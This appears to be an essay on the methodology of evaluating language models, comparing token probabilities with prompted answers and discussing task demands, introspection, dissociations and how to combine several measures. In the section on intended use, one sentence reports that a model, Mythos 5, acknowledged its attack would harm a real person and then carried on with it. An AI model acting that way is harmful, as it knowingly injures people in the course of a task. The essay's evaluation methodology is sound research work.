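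Extra time does help current models, at least when they use it to write. On the flanker task, for example, models were far more accurate when they could write out their reasoning. Katzir could reply that written reasoning changes the preceding text and therefore the distribution. But a person who works through a difficult sentence on paper also has new text to look at, and linguists don't conclude that the person's competence has changed.

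Katzir's argument also doesn't help choose between the two measures. A model computes the probability of a sentence in the same way as it computes the probability of answering "1" to a question about that sentence. If both probabilities directly reflect competence, they must reflect competence at different things.

Hu and Levy's proposal that string probability reflects competence has trouble explaining cases where prompting does better, because performance shouldn't exceed competence except through lucky guesses. The Ukrainian model Lapa, for example, did far better on forms of address when prompted than when measured by string probability. String probability is more plausibly itself a kind of performance, which length and word frequency can distort.

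Hu and colleagues defend string probability in a more limited way. They recommend comparing closely matched sentences, and warn that comparing loosely matched pairs can lead researchers to underestimate a model's grammar. They compare relying on prompted judgments or on the probabilities of isolated sentences to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Critics doubt that probabilities are a reliable guide at all, for example in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025).

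### Task demands

Young children who have an ability often still fail a test of it because they misunderstand the question or forget part of the story. Developmental psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. They differ from difficulty in that larger numbers make an arithmetic problem more difficult, while presenting it as a story about apples adds the demand of understanding the story.

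In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands affect weaker models most. They made two comparisons using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The first test compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list, where the choice was scored by comparing the options' probabilities. The tasks were to continue patterns of digits and solve trick questions. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. The second test compared prompted judgments with probabilities read directly from the model, using the last words of short passages and pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

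The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. The advantage also shrank on both tasks that Hu and Frank tracked during the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

Guessing may explain part of the result for the first comparison. A model that knows nothing about trick questions will choose the right one of two answers 50% of the time, but might produce the right number only 2% of the time. In log odds, the scale that Hu and Frank used, that gap is 3.9. A strong model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of only 0.8. The weak model therefore has the larger gap, even though it has no hidden ability. Hu and Frank report that small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but preferred other, odd answers much more strongly.

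The comparison on grammar avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% with either method. The trend there was only just significant (*p* = .046), and two of the five model families scored near chance when prompted.

Looking at the errors is a more direct way to detect a task demand. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) did this for the n-back task, which extends the 2-back to letters *n* places earlier. Even with detailed instructions and demonstrations, weak models made errors that fit a different value of *n*, as if they were comparing each letter with the wrong earlier one. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift into another. The best model still scored about 85% when it had to look ten letters back. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence that the weak models have limited memory.

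In later work, both Song and colleagues and Pasternak found that prompting was more accurate than string probability in some larger models. If prompts only added demands, prompted judgments could at best equal string probability. String probability must therefore have demands of its own, such as assigning sensible probabilities to text the model would rarely write.

Training may also affect which method is less demanding. Hu and Frank considered demands low when a task resembled what the model had been trained to do, and they tested only base models. Asking a question may be the less demanding method for a model trained extensively to answer questions.

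### The introspection test

A prompted judgment could be inaccurate and still be a report, however poor, of the knowledge behind the model's string probabilities. Song and colleagues tested whether it is such a report. They define introspection as a model's answers predicting its own string probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The test has five steps:

1. For each pair of sentences, subtract the log probability of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. This gives the model's direct preference.
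2. Ask the model about the same sentences and compute the log odds of the right answer, averaged over both orders when the prompt shows the two sentences together. This gives its prompted preference.
3. Across all the pairs, correlate the model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences.
4. Correlate the same prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every other model.
5. Check whether the correlation within a model is higher than its similarity to the other models would lead one to expect.

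The last step is necessary because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Two people who grew up in the same town may agree about which sentences sound right, so each can predict the other's judgments without access to the other's mind. Similarly, a model could predict its own probabilities fairly well from general knowledge of English. The most informative comparison is between two versions of one model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

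The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families and included nearly identical versions of OLMo 2. For this analysis, Song and colleagues excluded sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, which left 294 pairs.

The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded .25, even when both came from the same model. It was on average only .03 lower when they came from unrelated models, and it was not significantly different when they came from near-twins or other members of the same family.

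The answers were still informative, because they matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Similarity is the correlation between two models' direct preferences, and an increase of .1 in it went with an increase of about .01 in the correlation between one model's answers and the other's probabilities. But a model's answers had no extra advantage in matching its own probabilities. After controlling for similarity, the correlations between different models, whether unrelated or from the same family, were about .05 higher than the correlations within a model.

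The largest models showed no advantage either. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It used text from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, with 1,000 items of each kind.

Pasternak objects that this conclusion rests on a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Failing to find introspection doesn't show that there is none, and a larger closed model might give a different result. The low correlations also make an advantage hard to detect. A model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, so the estimate depends on the relationship staying linear up to that point. If it levels off for very similar models, a small advantage could go unnoticed.

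Other tests of self-knowledge have mostly given similar results. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the temperature setting used to generate their own text no better than chance, and no better than other models did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about how each behaves. When trained on data about the other model, each predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

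*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had the same record of its past behaviour (average correlations of .28 and .19). The outside model was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better at analysing such records.

There is also some positive evidence from Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict features of their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for similarity between models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another explanation, which Binder and colleagues had noted themselves. A model might internally work out the answer it would give and then report a feature of that answer, such as its second letter. This would use information that an outsider lacks, but it wouldn't require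 the model to examine its own workings.

### Production and comprehension

Song and colleagues conclude that prompted answers should not be confused with a model's knowledge of language. On one interpretation, those answers draw on factual knowledge about grammar, like knowledge of any other subject, and the probability a model assigns to a string is the better measure of its linguistic competence.

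Pasternak argues that neither string probability nor prompted judgment is the truer measure, because a language model may use different knowledge to interpret input than to generate output. String probability treats a sentence as something the model might write, while a prompted judgment concerns a sentence already in the prompt. Pasternak loosely compares the two to production and comprehension in people. The comparison has some appeal, since infants look towards named objects months before they can say the words.

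Under this account, either measure could do better, which the other two accounts explain less easily. But a prompted judgment differs from string probability in two ways: the sentence is in the input, and the model has to answer a question about it. Pasternak's weak results with yes/no questions suggest that the kind of question matters too. A cleaner test would move the sentence from output to input without asking for a judgment.

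Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, came close to such a test. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then computed the probabilities of the same tokens after a reworded request for a poem and after a prompt that presented the poem as something to rate.

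In the first comparison, rewording the request changed a token's probability by .010 on average, while the rating prompt changed it by .034. With four requests and three rating prompts, the ratio of the rating prompts' effect to that of rewording fell to about 1.8, mainly because the additional requests differed more from one another. Four other models showed the same pattern, and the difference was greatest near the beginning of the poems.

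The experiment shows that these models' probabilities depend on whether the prompt asks for a poem or presents one. It is weaker evidence of separate knowledge for production and comprehension. Word probabilities may differ between a poem somebody else has written and one the model is about to write, just as they would differ in a recipe. Marklová and colleagues also didn't collect ratings, so the study can't explain why a model's answers disagree with its probabilities.

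### What a dissociation proves

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a change affects one measure but not another, and they have often taken dissociations as evidence of two separate processes. In the invented flanker experiment, conflicting letters lowered the model's confidence but left its greedy answer unchanged. This dissociation does not require a second process, because the same probabilities determine both results and the written answer is just a less sensitive measure.

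Measures of human memory have long disagreed in this way. Older adults do worse than younger ones on tests of explicit memory that ask them to recognise things they have studied. But many studies found no significant age difference in a form of priming used to measure implicit memory, in which people identify a picture faster if they have seen it before. Many researchers concluded that explicit and implicit memory are separate systems and that only explicit memory declines with age.

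Ward, Berry and Shanks (2013), in *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory*, showed how a single system could produce the same pattern. In their data from 20 younger and 20 older adults, the age difference was significant for recognition (*p* = .04) but not for priming (*p* = .19). Their model assumes that each picture has one memory strength, which affects both measures:

recognition signal = strength + noise

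identification time = baseline − *s* × strength + noise

The average strength of recently studied pictures was 1.50 in the younger group and 1.10 in the older. For the younger group, *s* was 140 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of identification times across pictures was roughly 640 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if memory strength declines and everything else stays at the younger group's values.

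| Measure | Strength 1.50 | Strength 1.10 | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition signal | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Time saved on studied pictures | 210 ms | 154 ms | 56 ms | 0.09 |

The memory loss is the same in both rows, but detecting it through priming would take roughly twenty times as many observations. A study could easily find the first difference and miss the second.

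Ward and colleagues also fitted models with two separate memory strengths. After a penalty for their extra parameters, these did worse than the single-strength model for most participants. These data therefore don't require two memory systems, though they don't prove there is only one. The debate continues. In *Conceptual but not perceptual encoding leads to age differences in priming*, Al-Abdulla and Ward (2026) found an age difference in priming when people had first judged what an item meant, but not when they had judged how it looked.

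Researchers therefore need to compare the measures' sensitivity directly, not just test each one separately. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, did this for 16 brain-imaging studies that had reported unconscious processing of images. They found that brain activity was clearly more sensitive to the image than people's own responses in only eight of 80 experimental conditions. An experimenter who finds a significant effect in a language model's probabilities but not in its text should make the same kind of comparison.

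A double dissociation, in which the same change raises one measure and lowers another, is stronger evidence that the two measure different things. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, explain why using the example of a faulty barometer. If the needle sometimes sticks, a steady reading doesn't prove that the air pressure is steady. But if two barometers in the same room have needles that never move the wrong way, and one rises while the other falls, they must be responding to different things.

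Mistral 7B may show a double dissociation. Instruction tuning raised its accuracy on plausible sentences when measured with one prompt, but lowered it when measured by string probability. If both changes are real, a single quantity can't account for them. But the second quantity need not be separate knowledge of what is plausible, because tuning might have made Mistral better at answering questions while slightly distorting its string probabilities. The double dissociation is therefore compatible with an explanation based on task demands as well as with Pasternak's account.

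State-trace analysis extends this reasoning to many conditions. The researcher plots one measure against the other, as *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* did for people's ratings of sentences. If one quantity drives both measures, the points should lie on a single line, straight or curved, that only rises or only falls. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many well-known dissociations disappear in this analysis because they depended on assuming the line was straight.

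### Letting the intended use decide

Hu and Frank advise researchers to consider the purpose of an evaluation, such as whether they want to challenge a model or find out what it knows. Hu and Levy don't reject prompting. They point out that some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical.

For a system that people already use, what it writes should usually count most. If a language tutor built on a model tells a student that "Every child have studied" is correct, it doesn't help the student that the model gives "has" a higher probability. For the same reason, what the model does in a task should count for more than its answers about the task. Mythos 5, for example, answered that its attack would harm a real person and then carried on with it.

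Probabilities can still help predict behaviour too rare to show up in testing. A harmful one-word answer with a probability of .0001 would appear about a thousand times in ten million conversations. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities could find it without waiting for it to appear.

Researchers with other purposes need different measures. To find out what a model could do with better instructions or further training, they need the least demanding test they can devise, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. To study what a model can learn from text alone, they can compare the probabilities a base model assigns to matched sentences.

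Knowing what a result will be used for can settle which result to act on, but it doesn't explain why the results differ. A company can reasonably reject a model that fails the flanker task with the prompts its customers will use, whatever the reason for the failure. A psychologist who wants to claim that the model has weak inhibition still has to rule out other explanations for the failure.

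## How should several measures be combined into one claim?

A second measure adds evidence only if it could have contradicted the first. In the invented flanker experiment, the same probabilities determine both the greedy answer, A, and the confidence of .58, so a researcher who reports both is largely reporting one result twice. Sampled answers are drawn from the same distribution, which is why sampled and probability-based ratings agreed almost perfectly in the study by Contreras. Such agreement is a good check on the scoring software, but it is not further evidence for a construct.

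### What agreement is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on independence. Suppose that, before the experiment, the probability that a model has a certain effect is .30. A measure comes out positive, meaning that it shows the predicted difference, 80% of the time if the effect is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. After one positive result, the probability that the effect is real is:

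(.30 × .80) / (.30 × .80 + .70 × .30) = .24 / .45 = .53

A second positive result from an independent measure with the same rates raises the probability from .53 to .75. If the second measure can only repeat the first, the probability stays at .53. If an independent second measure is negative, the probability falls to .25, slightly lower than before the experiment.

Two measures are independent here if, once we know whether the effect is real, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that the strengths of the two results then multiply. Each positive result is .80 / .30, or 2.67, times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, so two together are about 7.1 times as likely.

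Most pairs of measures lie between full independence and repetition. Throughout the table, each measure taken alone has the same rates as before.

| Relation between the measures | Both positive if the effect is real | Both positive if it isn't | Probability after two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second repeats the first | .80 | .30 | .53 |
| They share some sources of error | .64 | .20 | .58 |
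| They are independent | .64 | .09 | .75 |
| They seldom give a false positive together | .64 | .03 | .90 |

The arrangement in the last row gives stronger evidence than independent measures would. A researcher can aim for it by working out what would most likely produce a false positive on the first measure, then choosing a second measure that would come out negative in that case.

### Robust results and shared errors

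Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. He argues for this practice by pointing out that if three methods each have a .30 probability of misleading us, independently of one another, the probability that all three do is .30³, or .027.

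However, the methods may not fail independently. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure inside bacteria that they named the mesosome. Most scientists now consider it an artefact. Stegenga and Menon explain that the observations shared a technique for preparing the samples. In research on language models, a shared set of items or instructions can also make measures fail together. For example, all 30 of CognitivEval's card-sorting prompts contained the same misprint.

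A conclusion can be true even if the tests supporting it could all share the same error. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. Critics objected that all six used the same purified sample, which might have contained a little protein. The conclusion was right, but the agreement among the tests couldn't rule out the possibility that protein in the sample caused the transformation.

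Using unrelated instruments isn't enough either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. Blond hair at the scene raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to .60, because 60% of the suspects from there are blond, compared with 40% of the others. Type A blood at the scene also raises it to .60, because the percentages are the same. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to .33. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that researchers need to know how their measures behave jointly, and they rarely do.

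Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that measures should be judged by whether each one eliminates a rival explanation, rather than by whether they are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles of pollen jiggling in water. He then saw the same movement with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals. These experiments were nearly identical, so many of the same faults could have affected them all. They were still persuasive, because the other pollens ruled out the peculiar shape of the first kind as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a force found only in living matter.

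This standard suits language models because any two measures of a model depend on the same parameters and so are never fully independent. For instance, asking a model to copy the centre letter is very similar to the flanker task, but it is still a valuable test because it can rule out trouble finding the centre as an explanation. Garner and colleagues recommended converging operations for the same reason. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account, but for agreement between theoretical models rather than between experiments.

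None of this helps much when the results conflict. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, considers conflict the usual situation and writes that robustness is then "worse than useless". In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it can travel through the air. Using more kinds of evidence had produced the disagreement, and there was no agreed way to weigh them.

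That view is too pessimistic when researchers know how sensitive their measures are. In the invented example, a negative result on the second measure lowered the probability from .53 to .25 because that measure detects 80% of real effects. If it detected only 35%, with the same rate of false positives, a negative result would lower the probability only to .51. A negative result from an insensitive measure therefore barely conflicts with a positive result from a sensitive one. But Stegenga is right that researchers rarely know these rates, and the results may not be on a common scale. For example, there is no standard way to convert a difference in log odds into a number of reasoning tokens.

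### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Correlations can help estimate how much two measures share. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate all the scores.

Suppose researchers test many language models for anchoring and framing. They measure each effect once by the models' choices between listed answers and once by the string probabilities of continuations. The correlations in this table are invented, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how closely a measure agrees with itself when repeated.

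| | Anchoring, choices | Framing, choices | Anchoring, strings | Framing, strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, choices | (.90) | | | |
| Framing, choices | .60 | (.90) | | |
| Anchoring, strings | .30 | .00 | (.90) | |
| Framing, strings | .00 | .30 | .60 | (.90) |

Scores for the same effect correlate at .30 across the two measures, while scores for the two effects correlate at .60 within one measure. A model's score therefore depends more on how the researchers measured it than on which effect they meant to measure. In the earlier equation, the construct contributes 30% of the variance, the method 60% and noise 10%. A researcher who saw only the .60 correlation between anchoring and framing choices might have claimed a general susceptibility to bias.

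Campbell and Fiske make four demands of such a table:

- The correlation for one trait across methods should be clearly above zero. The .30 may pass, depending on the number of models.
- It should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. It is, since those are zero.
- It should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by one method. This fails, because .30 is lower than .60.
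- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods produce the scores. Checking a pattern takes at least three traits.

The zero correlations between measures of different effects are optimistic. If they were .25, a correlation of .30 between measures of the same effect would be poor evidence that the measures capture anything specific to that effect. Model size alone could produce correlations of .25 between different effects, because larger language models tend to do better on most tests. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kearns in which simple statistical models of test scores tended to pick up a language model's size instead of its particular abilities.

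In studies of people too, the method of measurement often affects scores more than the trait being measured. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that assessed schoolchildren's character with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with the test's measure of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske also point out that what counts as method depends on the question. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of a personality questionnaire, but it is the trait of interest in a study of whether models flatter their users.

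Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original approach has no formal significance tests and that noise in the scores lowers the correlations. They recommend using several items for every combination of trait and method, estimating the correlations with the noise removed, and testing the differences between them. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students. Studies of language models usually include a few dozen models at most. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −.11 to .62 for a correlation of .30 and about .27 to .80 for a correlation of .60, so even the large difference in the invented table would be uncertain.

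Contreras used a check that needs only one trait and three measures. If a single property accounts for everything the measures share, the correlation between any two of them should be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, the judge models' ratings correlated at .53 with self-descriptions and at .59 with human ratings, so self-descriptions and human ratings should have correlated at .31 or higher. They correlated at .18, but with 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance.

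### Uses with language models in 2026

Researchers who evaluate language models have taken up the underlying idea. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, treats capabilities as constructs, so tests of one capability should correlate more closely with each other than with tests of another. The idea has been harder to put into practice.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two programs that derive psychological profiles from text. The two programs' scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average (range .01 to .12). Correlations between different traits were about as low, which the paper interprets as a sign that both programs measure the traits separately. But when two measures of the same trait hardly agree, low correlations between different traits are only weak evidence of this. The published matrix also includes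 only correlations between the two programs, so it can't show whether either program gives similar scores for different traits.

Sakhawat and colleagues propose a matrix in which the methods are ways of changing a prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or extending the conversation. The matrix classifies nine existing metrics and contains no correlations. It also pairs each method with only one trait, so paraphrasing, for example, appears only under instability. Without a second trait measured by the same method, researchers can't tell how much of a score comes from the method.

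Treating paraphrases as separate methods would overstate how different they are. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement across thirty wordings of one task is much closer to reliability.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 13 statements about shopping on Amazon to rate from 1 to 7. The statements covered the usefulness and ease of use of product recommendations, and the intention to buy again. To get varied data, the program assigned a random answer to a random first statement. The model then rated the other statements one at a time, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. Ratings of statements on the same topic agreed closely enough for Li and colleagues to report convergent validity for every model except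 LLaMA-2.

Agreement among the items of one questionnaire isn't agreement across methods. Two of the statements are "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon" and one that rates this as likely. A 6 next to the first gives a model an obvious reason to answer 6 to the second, so the two would agree even if the model were only keeping its answers consistent. Statements about ease of use also share words such as "easy" and "understand", which could be enough to set them apart from the other groups. The items in Contreras's questionnaire also agreed closely, yet the scores hardly predicted behaviour.

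### A procedure

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, divides a study into six stages: define the claim, validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and report only what the data support. As in Lin's earlier hierarchy of claims, stronger claims need more evidence. Agreement with human coders may be enough for a model that only sorts text into categories, but attributing a psychological property to a model requires convergent and discriminant evidence. Lin illustrates the risk of going without this evidence with GPT-4, whose accuracy on one false-belief test fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object *on* a box instead of *in* it.

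The workflow doesn't settle how to combine measures that may share their errors. The following steps do so for the claim that a group of models has weak inhibition:

1. State the claim and its limits. Here, the claim is that when these models answer without written reasoning, letters that indicate the opposite answer lead to errors because the models have trouble holding back the wrong response.
2. Predict a direction for each measure. Confidence should be lower for BBCBB than for XXCXX, and sampled answers should contain more errors. In a short Stroop test, conflicting colours should also lower accuracy. Copying the centre letter should be equally easy for both strings.
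3. Choose measures that are likely to fail for different reasons. The flanker task requires finding the centre of a string, and a Stroop test with a single word doesn't. Confidence and sampled answers from the same prompts count as one measure here.
4. Vary the prompts and the tasks. For the flanker task, this includes swapping which letters go with A and which with L.
5. Add controls and new stimuli. In DDCDD, the surrounding letters don't go with either answer. If a model does as badly on this string as on BBCBB, it probably has trouble finding the centre. Made-up symbols in place of letters reduce the chance that the model recalls a published test.
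6. Report every measure with its margin of error, including those that showed nothing.
7. Decide before the experiment how to interpret disagreement. If conflict lowers accuracy in the flanker task but not in the Stroop test, the claim might shrink to the flanker task, unless the Stroop test was too easy to reveal a difference.

Lin recommends registering such plans publicly, along with the rule for when to stop collecting data and a correction for running several tests. Researchers should also specify in the plan what counts as one observation, because thousands of answers to 16 stories are still evidence about only those 16 stories.

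The next table links patterns of results to the claims they permit.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| One measure differs between conditions, with one prompt | The output differs for this model, prompt and set of items |
| Written answers and token probabilities from the same prompts agree | The same claim, with a better estimate of the size of the difference |
| Token probabilities change but written answers don't | The condition affects the probabilities, and may or may not affect the answers |
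| Written answers change but the scored probabilities don't | The condition affects the answers, and the researcher may have scored the wrong token |
| The difference holds across prompts and new items in one task | The models show the effect in this task |
| Tasks with different likely failures agree, and the controls come out as predicted | The construct affects the behaviour of these models |
| Tasks agree in direction but rank the models differently | The effect occurs across these tasks, but no general ranking of the models |
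| Sensitive tasks give opposite results | Only separate claims about each task |
| Tasks agree, and changing the relevant activations changes the effect as predicted | A claim about how the model produces the effect, though a human-like cause also requires evidence about people |
| Several tasks agree, but only written answers are available | The same claim about the construct, if the tasks are likely to fail for different reasons |

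As the last row shows, researchers without token probabilities can still do a lot by sampling short answers repeatedly and, often, by counting reasoning tokens, but they cannot support claims about mechanism.

### A study of time in stories

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, came closer to this procedure than most. They note that most studies rely on a single measure. Their subject was grammatical aspect, the difference between "Rob washed the dishes" and "Rob was washing the dishes". The second version leaves the event open, so people are more likely to blame Rob when the story ends with a loud noise.

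The study used 16 short stories, each with two possible causes for a surprising ending, and changed only the verb describing the first cause. GPT-4o and the six models from CognitivEval received three tasks, each in 30 prompt versions. They judged whether statements about the outcome of the event were true, completed a partly blank word that could match a word from the event, and explained the ending in their own words. De Langis and colleagues compared the results with earlier studies of people. The table gives the share of expected answers in the first task.

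| Event in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

Using both positive and negative statements was a good control because it ruled out a habit of answering "true". The models mostly answered as if Lena had arrived. But the scoring is debatable. "Lena was running downstairs" doesn't establish that she never got there, so the option "can't decide" seems a reasonable answer.

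Comparing the conditions also shows an effect that accuracy alone does not. The models answered "true" to "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time after "ran". After "was running", they answered "false" 35% of the time, so they answered "true" at most 65% of the time. The verb form therefore changed their answers by at least 23 percentage points in the expected direction. For the negative statement, the change was at least 7 points. In people, the corresponding changes were at least 49 and 64 points.

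The results of the other two tasks support the same conclusion. The models' completions roughly followed the human pattern when the partly blank word came directly after the event. When it came after the ending, the models produced the matching word less often and the difference between the verb forms shrank. In their explanations, models gave the first cause more often when its verb left the event open, as people do, though most did so less often than people. A language model sorted these explanations by cause, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 128 (kappa = .93).

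According to the table of permitted claims, the study supports the conclusion that aspect affects these models' answers in the same direction as people's, but generally less strongly. It doesn't support a ranking of the models, because how close a model is to people can depend on the task. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was close to people in its explanations but not in the other tasks. The three tasks have different weaknesses, since completing a word depends on spelling and explaining an ending doesn't. But they all used the same 16 stories, so a peculiarity of those stories could affect every result.

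de Langis and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that language models process aspect in a fundamentally different way from people. That is a claim about mechanism, and all their evidence is text. They also suggest that models may handle aspect and causal reasoning separately, because success in one task didn't predict success in another. With seven models and three different formats, method variance could easily produce the same pattern.

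The paper states what the researchers expected from the tasks but gives no rule for interpreting results that disagree across tasks. When the models' explanations came close to people's, de Langis and colleagues speculated that the models were responding too strongly to an unusual verb form. That may be true, but without a rule set in advance, the results can only count against human-like processing. Researchers could test the idea by asking models to explain new stories in which the unusual verb form describes an event that couldn't have caused the ending. If the models named that event as the cause too, the verb form alone would account for their choice.

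### Cost, choice and composite scores

The computing needed for several measures is usually manageable. The narrative study used 16 stories in two versions, with 30 prompts and seven models, which required 6,720 explanations. Designing good tasks and controls takes more work, but it can replace some of the repetition. Suppose the construct contributes 40% of the variance in a score, the task 40% and the prompt 20%. Averaging over 30 prompts for one task raises the construct's share to about 50%. Averaging over two tasks with one prompt each raises it to 57%, provided the tasks' own contributions are unrelated.

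A more serious problem is that using several measures gives researchers more chances to find what they want. In the invented example with a prior of .30, one positive result raised the probability to .53. But suppose a researcher tries three independent measures and reports only that at least one was positive. At least one will be positive 99% of the time if the effect is real and 66% of the time if it isn't, so the probability rises only to .39. Readers who don't know about the other two measures will think the evidence is stronger than it is. Researchers have similar freedom when they choose a formula for scoring token probabilities. Registering the measures beforehand and reporting all of them removes most of this advantage, but researchers can still choose to register only measures that are likely to succeed.

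Composite scores discard information that the researcher already has. If one model has standardised effects of 0.4 on two measures and another has 1.0 and −0.2, both average 0.4, even though the second model's effects have opposite signs. Valencia-Clavijo's anchoring score had a related flaw, since it rewarded agreement between two quantities that weren't independent. An average is reasonable when the separate effects have the same sign and the measures correlate well across models. Even then, readers need the separate results to see whether one measure accounts for most of the total.
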